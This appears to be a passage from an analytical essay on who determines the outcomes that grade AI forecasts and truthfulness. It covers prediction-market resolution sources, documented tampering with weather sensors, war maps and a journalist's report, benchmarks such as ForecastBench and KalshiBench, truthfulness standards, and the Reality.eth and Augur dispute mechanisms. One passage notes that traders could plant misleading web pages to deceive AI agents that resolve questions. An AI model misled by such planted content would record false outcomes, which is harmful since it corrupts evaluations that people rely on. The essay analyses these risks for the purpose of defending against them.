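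Some wordings avoid the problem by naming several sources. Fortune (2024) reported that Polymarket's contract on the 2024 US election would resolve once the Associated Press, Fox and NBC had all called the race for the same candidate. A government would find it hard to falsify all three calls. If the three never agreed, the contract would pay on whoever was inaugurated, even if someone else had won the vote. In Venezuela, the same fallback would have resolved to Maduro, who began a new term in January 2025.

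A later Polymarket contract, on who would lead Venezuela at the end of 2026, ranks its sources. Its text on Struct, a site for browsing these contracts, puts the UN-recognised government of Venezuela first. The UN and a consensus of credible reporting are used only if that government doesn't clearly state who the head of state is. Traders at least know which source prevails, but the ranking doesn't protect them if the government clearly states something false.

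### Sources that became targets

Polymarket also offers daily contracts on the highest temperature in Paris. Until 19 April 2026 it settled them using one automatic weather station at Charles de Gaulle airport. On the evening of 6 April the station's reading jumped by about four degrees. On 15 April the reading peaked at 18.8°C in the late afternoon and began to fall. It then rose from 16.9°C to 21.9°C in twelve minutes, according to Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026).

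NPR's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026) reports that one trader bet $119 that the day's high would not be 18°C and made a profit of $21,398. Those odds implied a roughly 0.6% chance that the trader was right. The stake was 20 times the trader's typical wager, and the trader later deleted the account.

Reports of the winnings differ. *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets* (Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim) reports $14,000 for 6 April and $20,000 for 15 April. *Hair dryer trick behind €25,000 win?* (Mealha) reports that one user made almost €30,000 on 6 April, and dates the second spike to 19 April. That date is probably a mistake, because Polymarket changed stations that day. The $1.4 million reported in Insurance Journal is the total that all traders bet on the two days' contracts.

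Météo-France, the national weather service, filed a complaint with the airport police for tampering. Its statement to DL News cites both "physical findings regarding one of our instruments" and the sensor data. The popular theory that somebody used a battery-powered hairdryer comes from online forums, and nobody has confirmed it. French authorities do not appear to have announced an arrest, a charge or a finding since the complaint. It is still unknown who heated the sensor, if anyone did, and whether the winning traders were involved.

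Several people noticed the spikes quickly because they watch the station for their own reasons. Members of Infoclimat, an association of weather enthusiasts, flagged both. The meteorologist Ruben Hallali, who runs a firm that certifies weather-insurance payouts for clients at the airport, noticed that humidity had plunged at about the same time as the temperature rose. The analytics firm Bubblemaps found no other station in the area with the same jump. Polymarket still used the station for almost two weeks after the first spike, and it did not reverse the contracts it had already resolved. A more careful tamperer could have warmed the sensor by a single degree at the hottest time of the afternoon. That might have been enough to change which contract paid, and two stations that no one has tampered with can easily differ by a degree.

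In Ukraine, the suspicious change came from inside the source. The Institute for the Study of War (ISW), a think tank in Washington, publishes an interactive map of the front line. According to Meduza (2025), Polymarket had nearly 100 active markets on the war by mid-November 2025, with almost $100 million at stake. One was on whether Russia would capture a road junction in the town of Myrnohrad by 15 November. Under its terms, which Struct reproduces, the market would resolve to yes if any part of the junction was shaded red on ISW's map by the deadline.

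The junction turned red on ISW's map, although there was no sign of such a Russian advance. Responsible Statecraft's *Think tanker altered Ukraine war map before big Polymarket payout* reports that Polymarket paid the winners, some of whom stood to make up to 33,000%, and that the shading was gone by the next morning. In a statement on 17 November that did not mention betting, ISW (2025) confirmed an "unauthorized and unapproved edit" on the night of 15–16 November and apologised. The next day it removed a researcher's name from the map credits and its website. An anonymous source told Responsible Statecraft that ISW had fired the researcher, but ISW has not confirmed this. No public evidence shows that whoever made the edit bet on the outcome or took money from someone who did.

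The amounts and times are also uncertain. Struct shows $289,000 of trading in the contract with the 15 November deadline, while Responsible Statecraft reports $1.3 million in bets on whether Russia would take Myrnohrad, a figure that may include contracts with other deadlines. 404 Media's *'Unauthorized' Edit to Ukraine's Frontline Maps Point to Polymarket's War Betting* dates the false advance to just before 10:48 UTC on 15 November. That was early morning in Washington, many hours before the night that ISW named, so if both accounts describe the same edit, at least one has the time wrong.

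The contract's terms also excluded "temporary glitches or errors in the map". An unauthorised edit that vanished overnight seems to fit that description, but the clause could only help someone who knew about the error before the payout. The contract named a second map, from the Ukrainian project DeepState, for use only if ISW's became unavailable. A rule that required both maps to agree would have been harder to cheat. However, DeepState has objected to Polymarket's use of its data, and ISW told 404 Media that it "emphatically" does not consent to the use of its maps for betting.

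People noticed this edit because the false advance was so crude and disappeared so fast. If the editor had picked a street where the fighting was close, and the shading had stayed up for a few days, the edit would have been hard to tell from an honest mistake. Some Polymarket users suspect an edit of this less obvious kind in an earlier ISW map, which showed Russian forces holding a railway in Kupiansk shortly before a contract resolved, when rival maps did not. But mapmakers often disagree about a moving front, so the mismatch is weak evidence of a deliberate edit.

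*Gamblers trying to win a bet on Polymarket* (Fabian, 2026) describes how people pressured Emanuel Fabian, military correspondent of The Times of Israel, to change a published report. On 10 March 2026 he reported that an Iranian missile had hit open ground outside the town of Beit Shemesh and hurt nobody. Polymarket had a contract on whether Iran would strike Israel that day, and a missile that Israel had intercepted would not count. Strangers asked Fabian to change "missile" to "interceptor debris". Someone circulated a forged screenshot of an email in which he appeared to agree, and a bettor offered another journalist a share of the winnings for persuading him. Then a man calling himself Haim mentioned details about Fabian's family and threatened to spend at least $900,000 to "finish" him if the bettors lost that amount.

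Fabian writes that people had wagered more than $14 million on that date. The Washington Post's *A journalist reported a missile strike. Then came the death threats* (2026) reports that about $200,000 was at stake when the day ended and that another $7 million arrived during the dispute. The two totals may count different things, but by the Post's figures, most of the money arrived after Fabian had published. A source that seems too obscure to be worth attacking on the day of an event can therefore become a valuable target a week later.

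The bettors' argument had some basis. The Israeli army's daily report listed no missile strike, and under the contract "no" would win unless someone could confirm a strike within 48 hours. Fabian stood by his report because of the size of the explosion and what the army had told him. Nearly a week after the blast, Polymarket was still accepting bets on the question, and an army spokesperson had nothing to add. Polymarket condemned the threats and said it had banned the accounts involved.

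The public knows about this case because Fabian refused, went to the police and wrote about it. He told the Post that he had considered giving in, since the detail "doesn't really matter". If he had changed the word, readers would have seen an ordinary correction to a minor story, and no satellite or rival index would have contradicted it. Questions about small facts are attractive for AI evaluations because they are plentiful, but often only one person has looked into the answer and nobody else has a reason to check it.

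### When traders change the event itself

Some bettors manipulate what the source measures rather than the source itself. In February 2026 Polymarket launched a contract that pays $1 if the price of Bitcoin is higher at the end of a five-minute window than at the start. Dai, Jia and Yu (2026), in *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, found that after the launch, trading on Binance, the largest Bitcoin exchange, began to surge just before each window closed. Net orders in the final ten seconds rose by about 50%. The surge was sharpest when the contract was near even odds and a small change in price could decide the outcome. In those windows about a quarter of the price movement reversed within ten seconds, whereas a movement caused by real news would tend to last.

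Dai and colleagues classed about 1,600 windows with unusually heavy last-second orders as manipulated. When those orders went against a side that the market had given a 90–100% chance, that side lost 34% of the time, compared with 1% in normal windows. They identify 821 accounts as likely manipulators, with combined gains of $8.2 million. Those gains are weaker evidence of intent than the timing of the orders, because they chose the accounts for having profited in those windows. In August 2026 Polymarket began to settle on an average price, and soon the average covered the final 60 seconds. This cut the effect of a ten-second push to a sixth, and the unusual trading largely disappeared.

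The labels in this case were accurate, because Bitcoin did close in the direction they recorded. But a model that forecast Bitcoin well and had no information about the manipulators would have scored lower than one given data on where they had placed their bets.

Chakraborty and Das (2014), in *On Manipulation in Prediction Markets When Participants Influence Outcomes Directly*, work out what such a market's price means when the traders control the outcome completely. Alice and Bob each hold a private clue, 0 or 1. Alice trades first and Bob may trade after her. Then each casts a vote of 0 or 1, and the outcome is the average of the two votes: 0, 0.5 or 1. A trader who moves the price earns the resulting improvement in a proper score. With the Brier score, moving the price from a to b when the outcome is v earns

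(a − v)² − (b − v)².

Suppose Alice raises the price from 0.5 to p. She then earns more by voting 1, whatever Bob does. If Bob also votes 1, the outcome is 1, and he earns (1 − p)² by moving the price to 1. If he votes 0, the outcome is 0.5, and he earns (p − 0.5)² by moving the price back. These amounts are equal at p = 0.75. Bob earns more by voting with Alice below that price and by voting against her above it, so if she expects him to trade, she stops at 0.75. She then earns 0.1875 and Bob earns 0.0625, both paid by whoever funds the market. If she had raised the price to 0.8, Bob would have voted 0 and she would have lost 0.09.

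Alice sets the price at 0.75 to split the profit, and it reveals almost nothing about what she knows. Bob votes according to his clue if he doesn't trade, so she does better by setting the price at her real expectation of the outcome only when he is very unlikely to trade. If she thinks there is a 75% chance that Bob's clue is a 1, his chance of trading must be below about 4.6%. A small chance of collusion is therefore enough to stop her price from being an honest forecast.

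The model covers two people with equal power over the result. Chakraborty and Das exclude large elections, where one voter hardly matters. The model fits better when a few insiders can bet on something they decide, such as whether a company will release a product by a certain date. When Bob trades, his final price always equals the outcome, so his Brier score is a perfect 0, even though his vote depended on Alice's price and not on his own clue.

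## Who grades AI forecasts and AI truthfulness now?

Most AI benchmarks copy their outcomes from exchanges, statistics offices and databases. Many people have reasons to falsify the data in those sources, even though few have a reason to falsify a benchmark's outcomes directly.

### ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a benchmark that ranks AI systems against each other and against superforecasters, people with a long record of accurate forecasts. A program collects questions from nine sources, releases a set of 1,000 every two weeks, and updates the outcomes and the leaderboard every night (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, *ForecastBench*, 2025). The table gives the number of questions in the bank when the paper was written, who is best placed to falsify an outcome, and who might notice.

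| Source | Questions | Who could falsify an outcome | Who might notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACLED, a database of protests and armed conflict | 3,220 | A government that keeps reporters away, or ACLED's own staff | Local journalists and rival databases |
| FRED and DBnomics, which republish economic statistics | 218 | The office that produces the figures | Economists with independent data |
| Yahoo! Finance | 509 | Somebody at the site | Anyone who compares its prices with another site's |
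| Wikipedia | 428 | Any editor | Other editors, from the page history |
| Metaculus, Polymarket, Manifold and the RAND Forecasting Initiative | 2,060 | Whoever resolves the question, who on Manifold is usually its author | Forecasters and traders who lose by the ruling |

The program writes the dataset questions from templates, for example whether the number of protests in Niger will rise by at least 10% from this month's value. Questions about change give some protection against a source that always errs by the same proportion. If protests rise from 100 to 120 and ACLED misses half of them in both months, its count rises from 50 to 60, also a 20% rise. But if ACLED counts all 100 in the first month and the government then expels reporters, its count might fall to 60 in the second, and the label would be false. Governments are presumably more likely to expel reporters when protests are growing.

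Karger and colleagues resolve dataset questions to the latest available figure, whereas Kalshi's inflation contract ignores later revisions. Using the latest figure lets a source's corrections reach the labels, but a false revision can also replace a correct label long after the forecast.

One false label can also affect about three of the 1,000 questions in a set. Half of each set consists of pairs of questions from the other half, and each single question appears in two pairs on average. For each pair, models must give a probability for every combination of answers. Evaluators can also use the pairs to check whether a model's probabilities are consistent, which requires no outcome.

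Market questions can stay open for years. Until one resolves, Karger and colleagues score a forecast by its squared distance from the platform's crowd forecast of the day before, reasoning that crowds move towards the truth as the resolution date approaches. Lower scores are better, so no forecast can beat the crowd's while the question is open. Suppose the crowd stays at 60%, a model says 90%, and the event eventually happens. Before the question resolves, the model scores 0.09 and a rival that copied the crowd scores 0. Afterwards, the model scores 0.01 and the rival 0.16. Traders can change the temporary label by moving the crowd forecast, which costs little on a site that uses play money, but they would have to hold it there because the program fetches a new value every night.

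Karger and colleagues write that all questions are "ultimately resolved to ground truth", but for market questions the label is the platform's ruling. Metaculus and Polymarket resolved similarly worded questions about Venezuela's 2024 election in opposite ways. A benchmark that included both would have recorded that Maduro won and that he lost. The nightly process is automatic, so the contradiction would remain unless somebody noticed it and intervened.

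In 2025, superforecasters were clearly ahead of AI systems on ForecastBench. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that by July 2026 several systems were statistically indistinguishable from them. The best system, from Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median on market questions, and several others appeared to be ahead on dataset questions. The superforecasters had last submitted forecasts in 2024, so the comparison depends partly on statistical extrapolation.

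### Metaculus's contests between bots and people

Metaculus resolves its own questions. In its FutureEval contests, AI bots and a team of ten professional forecasters answer some of the same questions. Metaculus reports that 173 bots entered in spring 2026, including 62 that it ran itself. It scored 297 of the 327 questions and compared the bots with the professionals on 99, after leaving out questions with resolution problems.

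One typical question was how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter of 2026. Tesla publishes that number, so it could falsify the outcome without anybody at Metaculus doing anything wrong. Vehicle registrations would probably expose a large exaggeration, and investors would have reason to look for one. An exaggeration of a few hundred cars would be much harder to detect, and it could still change the recorded outcome if the question had a threshold close to the true figure.

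Metaculus's staff could also enter a false ruling, but they have little to gain. Metaculus bars its employees and their immediate families from its competitions, and its own bots did not compete for the $50,000 in prizes. Metaculus has some interest in how those bots place, but none reached the top ten in spring.

Forecasters who lost points by a bad ruling are the most likely to notice it. Metaculus has no independent appeals body, but a forecaster can ask for a re-resolution by tagging the administrators in a comment, at most once a week per question. Metaculus says that complaints about unclear wording need stronger evidence if nobody raised the problem while the question was open. This discourages forecasters from raising an ambiguity only after they have lost, but it also makes it harder to complain about a problem that they could not have seen earlier.

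Metaculus generally doesn't change prizes or official placements after announcing the winners, even if a successful complaint leads it to correct a label. A researcher who downloads the corrected labels could therefore compute a ranking that differs from the official one.

Staff time limits how far Metaculus can investigate. It normally rejects questions that would take its administrators more than about 15 minutes to resolve, which is enough time to look up Tesla's deliveries but not to check whether Tesla counted them honestly. For questions that might be among the most important 1% on the site, Metaculus can appoint a Resolution Council, a named person or group with authority over the answer. A council can use expert judgement when the written criteria don't settle the answer. But because the council is named, anyone who wants to influence the ruling knows whom to contact, just as the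 bettors who threatened Emanuel Fabian knew whose report they needed to change.

### KalshiBench

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) tests five AI models on 300 questions chosen at random from KalshiBench, a set of 1,531 questions with outcomes taken from the exchange Kalshi. All 300 resolved in October or November 2025, after the models' training data ended. Nel treats the exchange's ruling as the outcome and describes no independent check.

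Nel argues that Kalshi's legally binding criteria ensure "unambiguous ground truth", but a binding contract settles who must be paid, not what happened. For example, Kalshi's fallback formula for missing inflation data is unambiguous but can still produce a false label.

An official at Kalshi could issue a false ruling, and anyone who controls the source that a contract names could publish a false figure. Traders who lost money would have a strong reason to object, and the CFTC could investigate the exchange. This is an advantage over a benchmark whose labels nobody has a stake in. However, traders care about the contract's terms, and they have no grounds to complain about a false figure if the contract settles on whatever figure is published.

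The sample also includes 19 "mentions" questions, which are contracts on whether somebody will say a particular word. A speaker can settle such a question by saying the word. The label would then be true, but the benchmark would still penalise a model that had correctly predicted what the speaker would have said without the bet.

Nel removed contracts with missing outcomes or ambiguous criteria. Filtering of this kind hides how often those problems occur. His sample covers 46 days that overlap with the US government shutdown, when several official statistics did not appear, and it contains only four questions on economics. We can't tell from that number how many questions the shutdown removed.

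### Outcomes found by AI agents

FutureSearch, a company that builds AI research agents, has automated both writing and resolving forecasting questions. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, AI agents turned 2,500 news articles and company forecasts into 14,073 draft questions, of which 1,499 remained after filtering and removing duplicates. The questions concerned events between October and December 2025, and the system resolved them in January 2026.

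Three agents based on Google's Gemini 3 Pro, one of them with a different prompt, searched the web for each answer. All three agreed on 1,368 questions. An agent based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 decided the other 131. When two of the Gemini agents agreed, Opus sided with them 74% of the time. The system recorded 436 yeses and 1,058 noes, and annulled five questions. Opus made all five annulments, and the Gemini agents on their own would have made none.

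To test the system, an expert forecaster carefully resolved a random sample of 100 of the questions. The researchers compared the expert's answers with the system's and found four errors. One yes should have been a no, one no should have been a yes, and two questions that the system had answered should have been annulled. The researchers estimate an error rate of 4.9%, with a 95% interval from 1.6% to 9.8%. The expert took about 13 minutes per question, so the automated system saves a lot of work with a modest loss of accuracy.

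Some of the remaining errors occur because the agents have trouble with databases that require filling in a form, pages that load data only after a click, and long PDFs. The agents also struggle to establish that something obscure did not happen. For example, the Gemini agents wrongly answered a question about whether the US Treasury would add at least five Venezuela-related names to a sanctions list. They relied on a lack of search results, which is poor evidence about a list they hadn't read.

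In another case, the question was whether a government page had listed any road-safety grants during a certain period. Gemini based its answer on a "last updated" date in that period. Opus, depending on its prompt, either determined that it could not verify the answer or looked up archived copies of the page. FutureSearch's *Evaluating AI Forecasting At Scale* adds that Gemini tends to accept search snippets without checking them. When all three Gemini agents accept the same bad snippet, the tiebreaker can't correct the error because it never receives the question.

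The comparison with the expert measures how well the agents read the published record, not whether that record is true. If a ministry published a false figure, a careful expert and the agents would probably both copy it, and the researchers would count their agreement as a success. A sample of 100 is also small for finding rare corruption. If 1% of the 1,499 questions had a corrupted source, even an expert who could recognise every one would have a 37% chance of finding none in the sample.

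Nobody had a reason to deceive these agents, because FutureSearch generated the questions itself and no money depended on the answers. If the same agents resolved questions on a prediction market, a trader might publish a misleading page for them to find. An error rate measured without such attempts would be little help in estimating how often they would succeed.

### Why outcomes matter more when scores are close

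In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) reports that the professional team beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question. The professionals' lead had been 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.25 in spring 2026.

Metaculus compares forecasters using logarithms. Suppose the professionals give an event an 80% chance, the bots give it 75%, and it happens. The professionals gain 100 × ln(0.80/0.75), or about 6.5 points. If the label wrongly records that the event didn't happen, the formula uses 20% and 25% instead, and the professionals lose about 22.3 points. The false label therefore lowers their score by roughly 29 points. Over 100 questions, an average lead of 0.26 points per question adds up to 26 points, so one such label would reverse it. Reversing an average lead of 20.03 would take 70 such labels. FutureSearch's resolver, working without interference,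 gave two wrong yes-or-no answers in its sample of 100.

The summer result is too uncertain to show that the people were better, even if every label was right. Its p-value is 0.935, which means that two equally good teams would differ by at least this much about 94% of the time. With the variation that Metaculus found in spring, it would take about 19,000 questions to narrow the 95% interval to 0.26 points either way. Luck would largely average out over that many questions, but corruption that favored one team would not. If 1% of the labels were false and each lowered the professionals' score by 29 points, they would lose an average of 0.29 points per question however many questions Metaculus asked. Honest errors that hurt both teams equally would mostly cancel.

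Changing a label shifts the difference between two forecasters' Brier scores by twice the gap between their probabilities, so it is easy to estimate how many false labels would overturn a published ranking. In KalshiBench, only Claude Opus 4.5 beat a forecaster who always gave the overall share of yeses, about 40%. Claude's average score was 0.227 against 0.241, a total lead of about 4 points over 300 questions. Five false labels on events to which Claude had given 90% would cancel that lead.

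Label errors are less likely to change FutureSearch's ranking. Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.134 and OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 0.149, a difference that adds up to about 22 points over 1,499 questions. If 2% of the labels are wrong, or about 30, they could account for that difference only if the two models' forecasts on those questions differed by an average of 37 percentage points, always with Gemini closer to the wrong label. That seems unlikely, even though Gemini also did most of the resolving and would get credit for a mistake if it misread a question the same way as forecaster and as resolver.

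### Who decides whether an AI told the truth?

Forecasters can at least agree to wait for an event before grading a forecast. Many claims by AI systems, such as that a medicine is safe or that a war began for a certain reason, have no resolution date, so somebody has to decide whether they are false.

*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) proposes that AI systems should avoid "negligent falsehoods", which are statements that an AI system of the time should have been able to recognise as unacceptably likely to be false. A ban on lying would be hard to apply, because a lie depends on what the speaker believes and intends, and both are difficult to establish for an AI system. To apply the negligence standard, an evaluator needs to judge only the statement and the evidence that was available.

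Britain's overstated inflation figure for April 2025 shows how the standard would work. An AI system that gave the published 3.5% before the ONS announced the error would have said something false, but not negligently, because it could not have known the data were faulty. A system with access to current news that gave 3.5% as the true rate a month later would have been negligent. The standard becomes stricter as AI improves, because better systems can recognise more falsehoods.

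Evans and colleagues propose certification bodies to test systems before release and adjudication bodies to rule on disputed statements afterwards. They warn that political interests could capture these bodies and use them for censorship and propaganda. The Argentine government that fined consultancies over their inflation estimates could have used a truthfulness regulator to fine an AI company for giving a more accurate figure than the official one.

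One safeguard they discuss is to have several evaluators compete, so that none has the final word on what is true. Cavallo's online price index competed with Argentina's official one in this way. Competition would help much less if every evaluator relied on the same official data. It could also encourage AI companies to choose the most lenient evaluator, or users to choose the one that shares their politics.

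Collman (2022), in *Truthfulness, standards and credibility*, worries that if people learn that AI systems rarely state falsehoods, they will trust them more, even when a system misleads them with carefully chosen true statements. Asked whether bread has become unaffordable, a system could reply that the official price index rose by only 9.7%. In the invented case of the finance minister, the index did rise by that amount, so the reply is literally true and would pass a test that checks only for false sentences. Evans and colleagues recognise that truthful statements can mislead. The disagreement is partly over whether a narrow standard is a useful start or gives people more confidence than is justified. The answer probably depends on whether the public understands how little passing such a test shows, and I would not expect most users to read the details of what it covers.

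### A government sets the standard

In July 2025 President Trump signed an order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which requires the language models that federal agencies buy to answer factual questions truthfully and to acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. It also requires ideological neutrality, and names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of a dogma that models should not favour. Much of the truthfulness requirement could come from *Truthful AI*. The neutrality requirement includes a political judgement about which ideas count as dogma, and a company that wants a federal contract has to satisfy both requirements.

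The White House budget office issued instructions in December 2025 and gave agencies until March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. The instructions tell agencies to ask vendors for documents about their models and for a way to report outputs that break the rules. They set up no independent body to decide whether a disputed answer is true, so the agency buying the model makes that decision first. This power is much weaker than a general ban on false statements because it applies only to government purchases, but a large customer can influence how a company trains a model that the public also uses.

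Another order concerned state laws. A commentary published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, discusses a draft of it under which federal AI rules "must prioritize truth". The draft contrasted truth with "subjective safety standards" and with a Colorado law against discrimination by AI systems, a law it said could lead to false results. The version Trump signed in December 2025 directs the Commerce Department to identify state laws that require models to alter truthful outputs, and the Federal Trade Commission to explain when the federal ban on deceptive practices overrides such laws.

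The commentary quotes an international standard that defines accuracy as closeness to "the true values or the values accepted as being true". Where a government produces the accepted values, it can influence both those values and the rule that models must match them. The administration that issued these orders also dismissed the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, although there is no good evidence that the bureau began reporting its figures less honestly. If agencies applied it fairly, the requirement to acknowledge contradictory information would protect a model that reported doubts about an official number.

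The Colorado dispute is harder to settle with evidence. Suppose an AI system rates job applicants, and its developer adjusts the ratings because they put one group at a disadvantage. Whether the adjustment made the ratings less truthful depends on how well the applicants would have done the job. The employer learns that only about the people it hires, so nobody can check the other applicants' ratings against an outcome.

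## How does a bonded escalation game settle a dispute?

Many factual disputes have an answer that someone could check, but it is hard to find a checker whom both sides trust and who has time for every case. A bonded escalation game tries to settle most disputes without one. Anyone can answer a question by posting a bond, which they lose if the game rejects their answer. Anyone who disagrees can post a larger bond, and the sides keep raising the bond until one gives up or a final authority decides.

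### Reality.eth, bond by bond

Reality.eth's *White paper* sets out a simple version, which runs as a smart contract on Ethereum. Somebody posts a question, such as whether a country's inflation exceeded 10% last year, and can add a reward for the right answer. They also choose a waiting time and an arbitrator, who can give a final ruling for a fee. The game then goes like this:

1. Anybody posts an answer with a bond. It becomes the standing answer, and the clock starts.
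2. Anybody can post a different answer, or the same one again, with at least twice the last bond. This becomes the standing answer, and the clock restarts.
3. Until the clock runs out, anybody can pay the arbitrator to decide. The game freezes until the ruling arrives.
4. If the clock runs out first, the standing answer is final. The people who gave it get their bonds back and share the bonds posted behind other answers.

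Suppose inflation did exceed 10%. Alice answers yes, and Bob, who would profit from a false record, answers no. Neither backs down for ten answers.

| Answer | Posted by | Bond | Alice's total | Bob's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alice (yes) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | Bob (no) | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | Alice | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| 4 | Bob | 8 | 5 | 10 |
| 5 | Alice | 16 | 21 | 10 |
| 6 | Bob | 32 | 21 | 42 |
| 7 | Alice | 64 | 85 | 42 |
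| 8 | Bob | 128 | 85 | 170 |
| 9 | Alice | 256 | 341 | 170 |
| 10 | Bob | 512 | 341 | 682 |

The contract now holds 1,023 units. If Alice lets the clock run out, "no" becomes final and Bob collects her 341. To continue, she must post 1,024. She then gains Bob's 682 if "yes" wins and loses 1,365 if it doesn't. Compared with giving up, that leaves her either 1,023 better off or 1,024 worse off, so continuing pays if she puts her chance of winning slightly above 50%. (This ignores the possibility that Bob answers with 2,048.)

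A newcomer needs to be more confident. If Charlie posts the 1,024 for "yes" and wins, he takes Bob's last bond of 512 but must pay Alice 256, the size of her last bond, for giving that answer first. He risks 1,024 to gain 256, so without a reward on the question he needs to be at least 80% sure. The designers wanted to reward both the person who finds the right answer and the person who can afford to defend it, since they may not be the same person.

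Alice can pay the arbitrator instead of posting another bond. A fee of 100 units is reasonable when 1,023 are at stake, but nobody would pay it when only the first two bonds, of 1 and 2, are at stake. Escalation therefore reserves slow and expensive rulings for the disputes that people care about most, and the losers' bonds can cover the cost.

### Augur's dispute rounds

Augur, a prediction market platform that opened on Ethereum in 2018, replaces the arbitrator with the holders of its token, REP. Peterson, Krug and colleagues (2019) describe the system's second version in *Augur*. Whoever creates a market names a reporter, who has 24 hours to stake REP on an outcome. Other holders can then dispute this tentative outcome, alone or by pooling their tokens. If they raise the required bond, their outcome becomes the tentative one and a new round begins. If they fall short, they get their tokens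 back and the tentative outcome becomes final.

The bond needed in round n to replace the tentative outcome with another outcome, ω, is

B(ω, n) = 2Aₙ − 3S(ω, n),

where Aₙ is the total stake on all outcomes at the start of the round and S(ω, n) is the part already on ω. Say the reporter stakes 1 REP on yes. The first bond for no is 2 × 1 − 0 = 2. The total is now 3, of which 1 is on yes, so the bond for returning to yes is 2 × 3 − 3 × 1 = 3. The next bonds are 6, 12 and 24, doubling each time.

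The formula is designed so that the bond plus the stake already on ω equals 2(Aₙ − S), twice the stake on everything else. When the market closes, Augur destroys 20% of the losing stake and gives the rest to the winners. The losing stake is half the winning stake, so the winners earn 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, of their stake. A disputer who risks 100 REP to gain 40 needs to be about 71% sure of winning.

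Augur starts a fork if a bond reaches 2.5% of all REP, or 275,000 of the 11 million tokens. Even from the minimum first stake of 0.35 REP, doubling reaches that threshold in at most 20 rounds.

### The fork

A fork splits Augur into separate copies, one for each possible outcome of the disputed market (yes, no and invalid). Each copy has its own version of REP. Holders have up to 60 days to move their tokens to one version, and the move is final. Tokens already staked on an outcome can go only to that outcome's version. Augur permanently locks any tokens that aren't moved in time. The disputed market pays out according to the outcome whose version receives the most tokens, and Augur's other unfinished markets move to that outcome's copy of Augur.

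Peterson and colleagues argue that holders will choose the truth out of self-interest. REP has value because it earns holders a share of trading fees. Traders won't use a version whose holders lied about an outcome, so that version will earn no fees and its tokens will be worthless. Holders who want their REP to keep its value must move it to the version that matches reality.

The argument assumes that holders can tell which version that is. In 2006 the betting site TradeSports had a contract on whether North Korea would fire a missile that landed outside its airspace by the end of July. North Korea did so on 5 July, but TradeSports ruled that the conditions had not been met because the US Department of Defense had not confirmed it, as the contract required. Peterson and colleagues concede that a case like this could leave more than one version of REP with value. *Forking in effort-intensive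 Schelling game systems*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, uses the example of an Augur market on control of the US to raise the same possibility, with holders split between those who read the rules literally and those who follow their spirit.

Traders must also be willing to leave a dishonest version. If most holders choose a false outcome, all unfinished markets move to that version, and a trader with money in a football market has to follow. That trader may be annoyed by a lie about Venezuela's election but still expect honest football results. The truthful version starts with a better reputation but no markets. I think most traders would leave after a blatant lie about a famous event, but I am much less sure they would after a lie about an obscure one.

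The claim that a false version is worthless also assumes that future fees are large enough for holders to care about losing them, as they are on a busy exchange. If hardly anybody trades, the price of REP depends mostly on hopes for a revival, and holders risk much less income by lying.

Finally, enough honest holders have to act. Some will have lost interest, forgotten their tokens or left them with an exchange. Those who miss the 60-day limit face a penalty, but by then they can no longer help to decide the outcome.

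### How much money can a fork protect?

Even if most of this holds, somebody might accept worthless tokens in exchange for a large enough win. Let P be the price of REP before the fork, M the number of tokens, S the share that moves to the truthful version, and Pf the price of a token in the false version. To win, an attacker has to move slightly more than SM tokens to the false version and loses P − Pf on each. The attacker could gain at most Ia, all the money in Augur's unfinished markets, plus Ip, the money in outside bets that copy Augur's answers. The fork is safe if S is above one half, because too few tokens then remain for a false version to win. Otherwise, it is safe against attackers who want only profit if

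Ia + Ip < (P − Pf)SM.

Peterson and colleagues assume that false tokens are worth nothing, that half of all REP moves to the true outcome, and that outside bets come to no more than half of Augur's own. The total value of REP, PM, then has to be at least three times the money in Augur's markets. Augur aims for five times, and raises its fees when the value of REP falls short.

Less favorable assumptions can easily eliminate the margin between three and five. The required multiple rises to five if false tokens keep 40% of their old price, or if only 30% of REP moves to the truthful version. If both happen, it exceeds eight. Williams (2026), in *Augur (REP) Trading 7.5% Lower Over Last 7 Days*, puts the total value of REP at $9.72 million on 5 June 2026. Even under the original assumptions, that would protect only about $3.2 million in Augur's markets.

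Nobody can measure Ip, because two strangers can agree to settle a private bet by whatever Augur decides, and a rival exchange can do the same for thousands of customers. Peterson and colleagues call these parasitic markets. These markets increase the gain from corrupting Augur's answer without paying the fees that support the price of REP. Because they have no reporters to pay, they can also charge less and draw traders away from Augur, which lowers the price of REP. Peterson and colleagues had seen no significant parasitic betting on Augur, but knew of no solution to the problem. A benchmark that copies an oracle's answers also increases the gain from corrupting them, without paying the oracle's fees, if an AI company stands to gain from its ranking on the benchmark.

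The inequality also leaves out attackers who aren't after profit. A government might consider $5 million of worthless tokens a low price for getting the world to believe its election result.

### Unwatched questions, richer liars and delay

A false answer wins at the first bond if nobody challenges it. FutureSearch's expert took about 13 minutes to resolve a forecasting question carefully. If one answer in twenty is false, a checker needs more than four hours on average to find one. At $50 an hour, this costs about $217, so checking is profitable only if the liar's bond and any reward on the question total more than that. Checking becomes less profitable as the game deters more liars. If only one answer in 200 is false, finding one costs about $2,170.

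Reality.eth's designers also warn that an attacker could flood the system with correctly answered questions to hide a wrong one. This costs little because people who answer their own questions get their money back, apart from transaction fees. Arbitrators can charge a fee for each question to make flooding expensive. Augur gives REP holders a share of its trading fees for checking in each week, but they can collect it by buying a "participation token" without examining any answers.

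Even if somebody notices the lie, the liar may have more money. Alice knows that inflation passed 10%, but she loses 341 units if she can't raise 1,024, or the arbitrator's fee, before the deadline. Augur gives honest holders more time to raise money as the stakes grow. Once a bond passes 0.02% of all REP, the next round waits for a new weekly window.

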